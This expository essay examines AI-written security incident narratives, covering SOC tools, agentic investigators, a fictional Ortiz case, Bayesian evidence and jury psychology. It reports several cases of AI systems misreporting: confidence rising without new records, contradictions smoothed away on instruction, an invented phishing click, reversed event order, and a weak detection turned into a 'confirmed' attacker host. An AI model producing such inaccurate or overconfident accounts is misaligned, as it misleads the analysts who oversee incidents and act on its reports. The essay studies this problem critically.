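# When AI-written incident narratives convince analysts beyond the evidence

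## How records from several tools become one account

An incident narrative is a prose account of what happened in a security or operational incident. It is based on records, which are single items of raw tool output such as a log line, an alert or a lookup result. People used to write these accounts, but large language models can now query security tools themselves and have begun to write the accounts too. Microsoft's Copilot in Defender writes a summary whenever an analyst opens an incident. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded attacker events and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of the usual days.

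A well-written narrative of this kind can still hide that a record is missing, that two tools conflict, or that no record supports a connection. Whether it also makes analysts more confident than the records warrant is a separate, harder question.

### The operations center and its tools

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's systems and investigates alerts. Larger companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or buy the service from outside, according to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 practitioners. Junior analysts confirm and rank incoming alerts, and more experienced colleagues do the deeper searches.

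An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity matched a rule or departed from the normal pattern. It is not yet an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. It defines an incident, roughly, as an occurrence that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that breaks security policy. Analysts often need to investigate further to tell whether a suspicious event is an incident, and that analysis is most of a SOC's work.

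The analyst's main tool is log search, usually through a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. The SIEM gathers logs from across the network, lets analysts query them in one place, and applies rules that raise alerts. Endpoint monitoring runs on laptops and servers and records which programs started which others. The identity provider handles sign-ins and logs the account, time, network address and country for each. An email gateway records senders, recipients and attachments. Firewall logs record connections between network addresses and how much data passed. Threat intelligence services return a verdict on an address, domain or file, and an asset inventory lists which device belongs to whom.

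Each tool's log covers only part of an event. The firewall log has an address, the sign-in log has an account and the endpoint log has a device. To attribute all three records to one person, an analyst needs further records that tie the address to the device and the device to the person at that moment. Differences in format also make the records harder to combine. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of one field that appears as "src_ip" in one log and "sourceAddress" in another, and lists time synchronization among the problems to solve. It also describes blind spots. If only 10 of an organization's 12 directory servers forward their logs, events on the other two never reach the SIEM.

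Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, in *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, spent six months inside a corporate SOC and found that the work required ten or more tools and resources. Some endpoint agents there had stopped reporting for 4 to 18 hours, and others had not been installed properly. A search for activity on such a machine can return no results, just as it would if nothing had happened. When the logs did not settle a question, analysts often had to contact the affected user and wait for a reply.

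### The steps of an AI investigation

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a small AI investigator and described its stages in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* in enough detail to follow a record through them. Three separate calls to a language model serve as investigator, summarizer and judge, and ordinary code runs the queries between those calls.

The investigation starts with an alert, which may contain little information. The paper's alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". The code adds an overview of the network logs, with the number of events and the most frequent alert types and addresses. The investigator model then picks up to four ready-made queries, may write one of its own, and must add a keyword search over the plain-text logs. The logs cover 30 minutes, from 25 minutes before the alert to 5 minutes after it. If a record falls outside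 that window, or is in a log that no query covers, the later stages cannot take it into account.

The code then trims each query's results to at most five rows. One ready-made query groups web requests by path and returns a count and one example of the server's response code for each path. If 300 requests to a login page failed and one succeeded, the row could show either code, and the successful request may be the only one that matters.

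Next, the summary model writes an executive summary with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The verdict model gets its evidence only from this summary, so it misses anything the summary omits unless it requests another round of queries, which the design allows once. Confidence can also increase at this step. In the sample outputs that Eilertsen and colleagues print, the summary model rates "active scanning" at 0.5, and the verdict model rates it at 0.7 on grounds that are word-for-word the same. If both samples come from the same run, no record supports the increase, but they may come from different runs. The final verdict of "malicious" was right, since the logs did contain a real attack.

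Larger systems divide the work among several agents. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Legion Security, tests a design in which a coordinator assigns tasks to specialist agents for email, identity, endpoints and other domains. Each specialist can use only the tools of its own domain and sends back a summary, under instructions to report the key findings and "not every minor event". The coordinator merges the summaries into one report. Its prompt includes instructions to "Resolve any contradictions" and provide a unified timeline. The report format puts the core narrative of the attack before a full list of steps.

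That coordinator has no tools, so if the email and endpoint specialists disagree about a time, it cannot check which record is right. It can pick one time, report both, or use wording vague enough to cover both, but an order to resolve contradictions discourages it from reporting both.

The final stage can also add details that are not in the records. A language model trained on many accounts of attacks can fill in a step because attacks usually include it. It can also make a finding sound more certain. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, reproduces a report from a university SOC in which a domain flagged by 17 of 95 scanning engines became a "confirmed" attacker host.

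Despite these problems, AI investigation can still be better than none. When Eilertsen and colleagues gave their verdict model only the alert and the overview, none of 400 runs on the attack logs produced a verdict of "malicious". With the full workflow, between 81 and 100 percent of runs did, depending on the model. The test covered only one attack scenario and four small, cheap models, but the difference is very large.

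The LEGION results are more mixed and bear more directly on what ends up in the report. Amouyal and colleagues planted 74 kinds of attack in the logs of simulated companies and ran five agent designs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents' reports contained 82 to 88 percent of the attack's true indicators, such as the addresses and domains the attacker used, but only 61 to 72 percent of the indicators they listed belonged to the attack. Amouyal and colleagues attribute the false indicators partly to early missteps that "propagate silently" and shape every later query.

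They also tested four other models, with one run per scenario. In three of the four, a team of specialist agents listed nearly every true indicator, but it had lower precision than a single agent and found fewer of the attack's actual events. The comparison needs more runs before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that extra layers of summary can make a report look more complete while the investigation behind it covers less.

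An analyst reading a list of records has to work out who did what, in which order, why and how far it reached. A narrative supplies all of that in a paragraph, which executives and customers can read too. Microsoft says in its application card for Copilot in Defender that analysts can understand an attack's scope and severity without manually reviewing each alert, and one summary can cover up to 100 alerts. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that report writing is tedious and that its quality varies, and one SOC moved language models from a trial to production use for report text during the study.

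Order, cause and identity are relations between records, so a single record seldom contains them. The raw output therefore gives the least support for what the analyst most wants from the narrative.

### The Ortiz incident

A fictional case shows the problem on a small scale. A SOC has five records, with all times in UTC:

- (A) Email gateway, 08:40: a suspicious message reaches the mailbox of an employee named Ortiz. The gateway does not log clicks on links.
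- (B) Identity provider, 09:02: a successful sign-in to Ortiz's account from a new country.
- (C) Endpoint tool, 09:05: an encoded PowerShell command runs on laptop L14. PowerShell is a Windows scripting tool that administrators and attackers both use.
- (D) Firewall, 08:55: L14 sends 2.1 GB to cloud storage.
- (E) Asset inventory: L14 belongs to another employee.

From these an AI system writes the following narrative:

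> Ortiz clicked a phishing link. An attacker signed in with her stolen password, ran PowerShell on her laptop and then exfiltrated 2.1 GB.

Exfiltrating data means copying it out of an organization without permission. The account is short and clear, and it follows the order a security analyst expects of an attack.

The click is a gap, a point in the narrative for which no record exists. Ortiz may have clicked the link, deleted the message or never opened it, and the gateway's log would be the same in each case.

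The words "and then" contradict the firewall record, which logged the transfer at 08:55, seven minutes before the sign-in and ten minutes before the PowerShell command. The narrative reverses this order without comment. The firewall's clock may have been wrong, as sometimes happens, but nothing in the five records points to that.

The narrative also contains an unsupported link, which is a claim that connects two events without a record of the connection. It attributes both the sign-in and the command to one attacker, but the only evidence for this is that they happened three minutes apart. No record places Ortiz's account on L14, and the inventory assigns that laptop to someone else. Other claims in the narrative, including the claim that the password was stolen, need the same scrutiny.

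More ordinary explanations fit the records about as well. Ortiz may be travelling, the owner of L14 may have uploaded a backup, and an administrator may have run a script. Amouyal and colleagues include harmless travel sign-ins and bulk file operations in their simulated logs because such events look like attacks to anyone who does not know the employee. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, since large encrypted transfers at night match the usual signs of exfiltration. The model did not have the backup schedule, which would have explained the transfers.

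An analyst who trusts the mistaken Ortiz narrative will want to cut "her laptop" off from the network. If the analyst looks up the machine registered to Ortiz and isolates it, L14 stays online.

### The claim in three steps

The worry about AI-written incident narratives comes down to a claim with three steps, and it needs all of them.

1. Synthesis alters the evidence. Between the tools and the finished text, records drop out, conflicts disappear and links appear that no record supports.
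2. Readers take coherence for support. Coherence is how well the parts of an account fit together, whether or not they are true. Support is the relation between a record and a claim when the record makes the claim more probable. Microsoft tests Copilot in Defender for coherence and for groundedness, meaning agreement with the source data, as separate measures, and a reader who has only the text can judge the first far more easily than the second.
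3. Review does not correct the result. Microsoft warns that summaries may be inaccurate or incomplete, and it tells customers to have a qualified analyst review them before anyone acts. If that review works, faults in the text cost some time and do little other harm. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed doubt that it always will, and over-reliance on the models was among their central concerns. Their doubts are perceptions, however, and an interview study cannot measure how often an analyst lets a faulty account through.

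## What evidence supports, and why coherence is not enough

The usual measure of how strongly a record supports a claim is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often such a record turns up when the claim is true with how often it turns up when the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(record | claim true) ÷ P(record | claim false)

P(x | y) means the probability of x given y. A record supports the claim if its ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and has no bearing on it if the ratio is exactly 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after seeing the record are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio.

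Someone signed in to Ortiz's account from a new country. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 percent of stolen accounts show such a sign-in within a month, compared with 10 percent of accounts that haven't been stolen. The sign-in is then five times as likely if the account was stolen, so it multiplies the odds of theft by 5. If those odds were 1 to 100 beforehand, they rise to 5 to 100, a probability of just under 5 percent. The sign-in supports theft, but theft is still very unlikely. A checker who passes a claim only when the records are enough to assert it should not pass "an attacker signed in".

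Attackers often run encoded PowerShell and move large encrypted files at night, but the ratio depends just as much on how often everyone else does these things, which is easy to overlook. The language model that kept flagging a company's nightly backups had information only about how often attackers behave this way.

### Events and links

The firewall log is strong evidence that laptop L14 sent 2.1 GB to cloud storage, since the log would hardly contain that entry otherwise. A link between two events is harder to support, because both events can be certain while the link is false. To assess a link, an analyst compares the records expected if the events are connected with those expected if they happened separately.

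The Ortiz narrative attributes the 09:02 sign-in and the 09:05 PowerShell command to one attacker. Both records would exist whether one person or two were at work, so their existence alone leaves the odds of a link almost unchanged. The three-minute interval could be stronger evidence, depending on how often such commands run. If laptops across the company run 20 encoded commands an hour at random times, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one falls in a given three minutes. Even if an intruder were certain to run one that quickly, the interval would multiply the odds of a link by no more than 1.6. If the company has only one such command a day, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent, and the interval could multiply the odds by up to 480. None of the five records contains the rate, and the narrative would read the same at either one.

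### Longer stories are less probable

The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). By this conjunction rule, a story cannot be more probable than its least probable part.

The Ortiz narrative can be broken into four links: the click gave away the password, whoever took the password made the sign-in, the same person ran the command, and the command led to the transfer. If each link has a probability of 0.8 given the links before it, the probability of the story falls from 0.8 after the first link to 0.64, 0.51 and finally 0.41. The whole story is then more likely false than true, even though each link is likely. Even 0.41 is too high, because the firewall logged the transfer before the command.

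The extra links still make the narrative read better. If it includes only a sign-in followed by a command, readers wonder how the attacker got the password, and the click supplies an answer. Many readers then judge the fuller version more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Analysts can act on part of a story. The links up to the sign-in have a 0.64 probability of all being true, which is enough to justify resetting Ortiz's password. A notice to customers about stolen data needs all four links to be true.

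In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used the conjunction rule to argue against coherentism, the theory that a belief's justification comes from how well it fits with other beliefs. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) reproduces their example. A detective has several eyewitnesses against a Mr. Dunnit, who also had a motive, but another credible witness claims to have seen Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time of the murder. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin removes the conflict, so the detective's beliefs become more coherent, but they are less likely to be all true because there is one more that could be false. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence is not truth conducive, meaning that more coherence does not make beliefs more likely to be true.

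Merricks accepted the proof but not the conclusion. He argued that someone whose chief aim was to hold no false beliefs would do best to believe almost nothing. He looked instead at how probable each particular belief is, and Dunnit's guilt is more probable with the twin than without. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied differently in 2002, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. They argued that the larger set of beliefs comes with an extra piece of evidence, which a fair comparison has to count. They constructed a case in which the larger, more coherent set is also more probable once all the evidence counts.

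Both replies depend on the detective having found evidence of a twin. Suppose instead that the detective wrote a twin into the case file because a twin would clear up the conflict. That adds no new evidence, so the longer story is less probable than the shorter one, and Dunnit's guilt is no more probable than before. The click in the Ortiz narrative was likewise added without evidence.

### Two alerts or one

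Suppose the odds of an intrusion on a server are 1 to 100, and an endpoint tool and a SIEM each raise an alert with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the alerts are independent, the odds become 25 to 100, a probability of 20 percent. But the SIEM rule may fire whenever the endpoint tool writes its log entry. In that case the SIEM alert follows the endpoint alert whether or not there is an intruder, so it contributes a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 5 to 100, a probability of about 5 percent. A narrative could describe either case as "two separate tools flagged the server".

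Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, define a report as independent if, once it is settled whether the reported fact holds, neither the other facts nor the other reports change the probability of the report. Independent reports can still agree often. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, notes that two partly reliable witnesses who have never communicated will tend to support each other, because the facts they respond to are correlated. Two good detection tools will often fire together for the same reason. An analyst can test whether the tools are independent by checking whether a false alert from one makes a false alert from the other more likely. Tools that share some of their inputs will usually fall between the 5 percent and the 20 percent.

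An analyst who has multiplied the ratios, counting each independent record once, should not add a bonus because the records fit together. Shogenji's *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* studies a simple model with several independent pieces of evidence for one hypothesis. In that model, the prior probability and each piece's own relation to the hypothesis fully determine the hypothesis's probability given all the evidence.

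### From coherence to truth

People treat a good fit as a sign of truth, and they are often right. In a classic 1946 defense of the practice, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher C. I. Lewis considers several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each could have told any of a huge number of false stories, so they are very unlikely to agree on one by chance. The most likely explanation is that they are telling the truth.

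For an incident narrative, the same argument runs as follows:

1. The records are independent of one another.
2. Each record is fairly reliable, so it is clearly more likely to appear if the thing it indicates is true.
3. Rival accounts fit the records worse.
4. Nobody built the account to fit.
5. So a coherent account of all the records is probably true, unless it was extremely improbable to begin with.

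This argument is good when its premises hold, but they are much harder to satisfy when the account comes from a system instructed to produce a story.

Records from separate tools can be independent, but the sentences of a narrative are not, because a language model bases each sentence partly on the ones before it. Its sentence about the PowerShell command depends on its sentence about the sign-in as well as on the endpoint log. Five sentences that agree are therefore not five independent pieces of evidence. The selection of records can also create dependence. Amouyal and colleagues found that early missteps shaped their AI investigators' later queries, and an agent that searches only where its theory leads it to look will tend to find records that fit the theory.

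A source's reliability depends on the claim. The identity provider is an excellent source on whether a sign-in took place but a poor one on who was at the keyboard. The email gateway does not log clicks, so its likelihood ratio on whether Ortiz clicked the link is 1. Lewis held that coherence can only amplify credibility that the individual reports already have. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherentist, replied in 1985 that independent agreement was enough by itself. Olsson proved that Lewis was right on the standard definitions. If independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, combining them leaves the probability unchanged, however well they agree. Coherence also adds nothing to perfectly reliable reports, which are all true anyway, so it can help only with records that are informative but fallible.

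A reader given a single narrative has no rival to compare it with. One of the oldest objections to coherentism is that for any coherent set of beliefs there may be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. In the Ortiz case the rival is the harmless account of travel, a backup and an administrator's script. That account is also a conjunction, so the same rule applies to it, but combining the three events lowers its probability only slightly if they all happen daily in a large company. The harmless account also fits the firewall's time of 08:55, while the attack narrative fits only if a clock was faulty.

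The remaining premise is that nobody built the account to fit, and this is the premise an AI-written narrative most plainly breaks. Lewis wrote that the coherence of a story "fabricated out of whole cloth, the way a novelist writes a novel" would be no evidence of fact. Coherence can have its own likelihood ratio, and invented figures show why Lewis was right. Suppose a human investigator who reports loose ends produces a tidy account in 80 percent of the cases where the account is correct and in 20 percent of those where it is wrong. Tidiness then has a ratio of 4, so it is some evidence that the account is correct. If a system instructed to resolve contradictions, like the LEGION coordinator, produces a tidy account in 98 percent of the correct cases and 95 percent of the wrong ones, the ratio is 1.03 and tidiness is almost no evidence.

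Real rates will differ from system to system, and a model that has to work from actual records has less freedom than a novelist. Detectives also write their accounts after collecting the evidence, and that is not a fault. But an account's fit with the evidence is weak support unless the account could have failed to fit. A writer who can invent a click or ignore a timestamp will seldom fail to produce a coherent story. The reader then loses a useful warning, because incoherence is often a good reason to look again.

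### The impossibility theorems

Even when the first two premises hold and every report is independent, informative and equally reliable, the more coherent of two accounts is not always the more probable.

One of Olsson's examples shows that more coherent reports can deserve less trust. In one room, two people watch a die roll and both report a one. In another, a hundred people watch a die roll, and ninety-nine report a one while the last reports "a one or a two". If coherence means the degree of agreement, the two witnesses are more coherent, but anyone would trust the hundred more. Similarly, a slightly untidy account that draws on many independent records can deserve more trust than a perfectly tidy one that draws on two.

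Bovens and Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence gives the right answer every time, though a different measure might give the right answer about the die. The first version of their theorem appeared in a 2003 book. In their 2006 paper, they compare two sets of three claims, with a separate source for each claim. Both sets start with a 5 percent chance of being entirely true and differ only in how the remaining probability is spread. Bovens and Hartmann state the sources' reliability on their own scale, which the table converts into likelihood ratios.

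| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: all three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| After three reports with a ratio of 2: all three true | 17% | 15% |
| After three reports with a ratio of 10: all three true | 61% | 65% |

Set 1 is more likely to be entirely true when the sources are weak, and Set 2 when they are strong. The order changes because strong sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is a single false report, to which Set 1 is more exposed. A measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims must rank the two sets without regard to the sources. Whichever set it ranks higher, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption behind this result is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

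In *Against Coherence* (2005), Olsson proves that no measure of coherence can both distinguish between cases of agreeing testimony and always rank the more probable case as more coherent. The theorem needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Their reliability is uncertain, and their agreement changes how much trust they deserve. For any coherence measure whose value varies with the claim's prior probability, Olsson shows how to choose the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable so that the less coherent case is the more probable one.

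In a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) questions the assumption that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims. If it did, one witness who repeats a strange story several times would be as coherent as several witnesses who each tell it once, which seems wrong. Coherence may also include explanatory connections that do not reduce to probabilities.

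Huemer's other objection is to Olsson's view of what to hold fixed when comparing sets of claims. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims in a set are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If the claims in two sets have the same separate probabilities, the set with the higher score is also more probable. Olsson refuses to hold those probabilities fixed because they are not independent of coherence. Huemer argues that this refusal depends on a faulty rule about what "other things being equal" means.

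Other philosophers accept the theorems and defend a looser connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that higher coherence usually goes with higher probability on almost every established measure. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, go further, although Hartmann co-authored the earlier theorem. They propose a new measure and argue that coherence is probably "our best available guide to truth" when more direct evidence is lacking.

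The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee but leave room for coherence as a fallible clue. This modest result matters less for incident narratives than the failure of the theorems' premises. Both theorems assume that the reports are independent and informative, and the sentences of an AI-written account are neither. Hartmann and Trpin's defense likewise assumes independent, partly reliable sources. It also applies where more direct evidence is unavailable, but analysts in a SOC can often get such evidence with a single query.

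### Inference to the best explanation

Analysts rarely have the figures needed to calculate a likelihood ratio, so they usually infer to the best explanation, comparing the accounts that would explain the records and accepting the one that explains them best. This is reasonable because a hypothesis that explains a surprising record makes that record more probable than it would otherwise be, so explanatory power often goes with a high likelihood ratio. An explanation also suggests where to search next, which a list of probabilities may not do. David Glass has proposed using measures of coherence to rank hypotheses by how well each one coheres with the evidence, which is a much better test than how well the sentences of a narrative cohere with each other.

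The method would reject the Ortiz narrative if analysts applied it strictly. Under the philosopher Paul Thagard's principles for judging explanations, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observations have some credibility of their own, contradictory claims do not cohere, and an explanation becomes less coherent as it needs more hypotheses. The narrative contradicts an observed time, and it assumes a click and a stolen password that no tool recorded.

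Even when an analyst applies the method carefully, the best available explanation may be improbable, either because the probability is divided among several candidates or because nobody has thought of the true one. An attack story with a probability of 0.41 can be more likely than each alternative and still be more likely false than true. An analyst who reads only the chosen story cannot tell which alternatives were considered or how close they were in probability.

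Comparing explanations is most useful when it leads to a record that would distinguish between them. L14's sign-in history could show whether an administrator or someone else was using the laptop at 09:05. The backup schedule could explain the transfer, and a call to Ortiz could settle whether she was abroad.

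## Why a coherent account convinces readers

Psychologists have found that people with a lot of evidence to consider usually put together a story of what happened, and are about as confident in their conclusion as they are in the story. Few people who read about an incident work out likelihood ratios or write down the rival explanations. Most of the psychologists' research used mock jurors, whose evidence resembles a SOC's in some ways: there is a lot of it, it arrives out of order, and nobody observed some of the most important events.

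### The story model

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie divide a juror's decision into three stages. The juror builds a story that explains the evidence, learns from the judge what each possible verdict requires, and picks the verdict that best fits the story. In their chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, edited by Klein and colleagues (1993), they say a distinctive assumption of their model is that the juror decides from the story rather than from the raw evidence.

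Jurors build the story from testimony and general knowledge. They know how similar events usually go and what parts a story needs, such as a triggering event, a goal, an action and a consequence. When the testimony lacks one of these parts, they infer it.

In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington name three properties that make jurors confident in a story:

- Coverage is the share of the evidence that the story accounts for.
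- Coherence combines consistency, plausibility and completeness. A consistent story contradicts neither itself nor evidence the juror believes, a plausible one matches the juror's knowledge of what typically happens, and a complete one has all its expected parts.
- Uniqueness is the absence of another coherent story. If there are two, the juror has less confidence in either.

Someone who reads the Ortiz narrative without the records can judge its plausibility and completeness. It seems plausible because the attack follows a familiar pattern, and complete because the click explains how the attack began. It also seems unique because it is the only story on the page. The narrative gets the time of the transfer and the owner of the laptop wrong, so it fails on coverage and on consistency with the evidence, but readers can discover this only by checking the records.

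Plausibility also varies with the reader. At O.J. Simpson's murder trial, the defense argued that a racist detective had planted blood evidence. In an analysis they call speculative, Hastie and Pennington suggest that African-American jurors found this easier to believe because they knew of more cases of police misconduct. Security analysts know many stories about attacks and few about backups, so their experience could make an attack narrative more convincing to them than to an outsider.

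### Experiments with the order of evidence

In early interviews, Pennington and Hastie found that jurors who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence. In a later memory test, people tended to say they recognized sentences that fitted the story behind their verdict, including some they had never heard. If analysts' memories work the same way, a reader of the Ortiz narrative might later remember a record of the click. Neither study proved that stories cause verdicts, because people could have decided first and then built a story to justify the decision.

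To test for cause, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy the stories were to build. They reported the experiment in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987) and published it in full in 1988. They played 130 college students a taped summary of a real murder trial, with 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defense statements. Each side's statements came either in the order the events happened (story order) or in the order witnesses gave them at the trial (witness order). The table gives the percentage of students who voted guilty.

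| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same 100 sentences, but their conviction rates ranged from 31 to 78 percent. Each group had only about 32 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but a gap that wide would very rarely occur by chance.

The results on confidence fit the model less well. Students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and it seems to conflict with uniqueness, since two clear rival stories ought to leave people less sure. Perhaps people become more confident simply because the material is easy to follow.

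In 1992 Pennington and Hastie again found that making a story easier to construct from the evidence changed people's verdicts. It also changed how much weight they gave to evidence about a witness's credibility. Memory for the evidence was equally good in every condition, so better recall cannot explain the effect. In two further experiments from the same paper, people who made one global judgment at the end behaved as the story model predicts, while those who gave a judgment after each block of evidence adjusted their previous one up or down, as a simple linear model predicts.

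Judging evidence item by item can favor whichever side comes last. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defense evidence. People who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67 percent when the prosecution came last and at 48 percent when the defense did. People who judged only after each complete set showed no reliable effect of order.

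Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece or set of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, then used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of guilt those answers implied. The piece-by-piece judgments roughly matched the implied figures. When people judged the evidence in sets and the defense came last, they put guilt at 50 percent, although their own answers implied 63 percent. Each method therefore has its own weakness, and analysts who go through records one at a time should at least vary the order.

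An early summary may matter even more than the order of the evidence. *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999) mentions an unpublished experiment in which 75 percent of mock jurors convicted when an opening statement previewed the prosecution's story, compared with 40 percent when it previewed the defense's. An analyst using Copilot in Defender can likewise read a story of the incident before seeing any records.

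### Coherence shifts

Once people favor a conclusion, they start to see the evidence differently. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon showed this in 1999 using an invented lawsuit, and *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001) used the same case to find out when the change begins. In the lawsuit, a software company called Quest sues an investor, Smith, for libel over a message he posted online before the company collapsed. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith acted out of spite, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone network.

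Students first answered similar questions about unrelated people and companies. They then read the case and rated the arguments before and after giving a verdict. On a scale from −5 to 5, where higher scores favored Quest, students who later sided with Quest and those who later sided with Smith started 0.80 apart. After they read the case, the gap was 2.23 before the verdict and 2.55 after it. At first, a student's view on one point did not predict their views on the others, but after reading the case, students who favored one side on one point tended to favor it on most of the others.

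Some of this change is reasonable. If Smith's message was well founded, he is more likely to have posted it for a good reason. But the comparison of the internet to a newspaper has nothing to do with Smith's motives. Holyoak and Simon also altered just one of the twelve arguments in the case, which shifted ratings of all the others, including those unrelated to it.

The shift occurs even when readers don't have to decide the case. In their second experiment, Simon and colleagues told 125 students only to memorize the case, and in the third they told some students to prepare to explain it to someone else. The students' ratings still moved apart by about as much as before. An analyst who reads a narrative only to brief a colleague might therefore end up favoring its conclusion. Students divided almost evenly between Quest and Smith, which suggests the case was hard, but around 90 percent in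 each experiment reported at least moderate confidence in their verdict.

*Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* (Glöckner and Engel, 2013) cites 2004 work by Simon and colleagues as evidence that the distortion causes overconfidence, mainly because people devalue evidence that conflicts with their view. Researchers have found similar shifts in choices between apartments and in judgments of how far to trust weather forecasters. Warnings may do little to prevent these shifts. According to *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study of jury verdict procedures, mock jurors in earlier experiments distorted new evidence to fit their existing view even when the judge instructed them not to, and they did so more when they were confident.

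Glöckner and Engel tested whether the legal standard of proof still affects verdicts despite these shifts, and found that it does. Mock jurors convicted less often when the instructions required proof beyond reasonable doubt than when they required only that guilt be more likely than not. However, large changes to the probabilities attached to the evidence, with the other facts kept the same, had no detectable effect on the conviction rate or the estimated probability of conviction.

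As an example of the danger, they describe jurors who treat a witness who is 80 percent sure like one who is 99 percent sure. In odds, those are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1. A reader of an incident narrative may likewise treat a domain flagged by 17 of 95 scanning engines much like one flagged by 90, because either one is "the attacker's domain" in the story. The result on standards of proof is more encouraging, because it suggests that a clear rule about how much proof an action needs could influence analysts more than a confidence score does, although nobody in these experiments was a security analyst.

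### Hearing only one side

An incident narrative usually argues for a single explanation. In a 1996 study of such one-sided evidence, Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky gave people the background facts of legal disputes and the arguments of one side or both, then asked them to predict how jurors who had heard both sides would decide. People who read one side knew they were missing the other, and could use the background facts to work out what it might be. Their predictions still leaned toward the side they had read, and they were more confident and less accurate than people who had read both. Asking them to consider the strength of the other side's case reduced the bias but did not remove it.

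The biased predictions might be excusable, because people may reasonably assume that an experimenter who shows them an argument considers it important, and because it is hard to guess arguments one has never seen. Neither reason explains why people with less information were more confident.

Adding a rival story does not always help, though. Hastie reports that mock jurors convicted in 48 to 54 percent of cases when the defense told a weak story, compared with 42 to 45 percent when it told none. The difference was not statistically reliable, but the weak story did not help the defense. An AI system that adds "this could also be routine activity" to an attack narrative might give the reader little protection. A useful alternative has to explain the records in as much detail as the attack story does.

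A real trial shows how much a developed rival account can change the meaning of a piece of evidence. Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, describes the prosecution of Mark Jensen for poisoning his wife Julie in 1998. Before she died, Julie gave a neighbor a letter in which she named her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution treated it as the words of a frightened woman. The defense said she was depressed, had planned her own death and had written the letter to frame him. Griffin considers the letter arguably consistent with either story, but one juror called it a "clear road map" to conviction.

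### Added detail

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a fuller story more likely than a shorter one. They described a woman named Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned about discrimination, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 percent chose the second.

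Two of Tversky and Kahneman's other experiments come closer to incident narratives. In one, some people judged how likely it was that a man under police investigation had killed an employee. Others judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The group given the motive judged its version more likely, although that version covers only some of the ways the killing could have happened. In the other experiment, in 1982, they asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. One group gave an average of 0.14 percent. A second group, asked about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations, gave 0.47 percent. The invasion supplied a cause, much as the click does in the Ortiz narrative.

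Critics think the Linda experiment shows a misunderstanding more than an error of reasoning. When the two options appear side by side, readers may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 percent still made the error. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains only some of the result. It cannot easily explain the forecasters' answers, since each group saw only one version.

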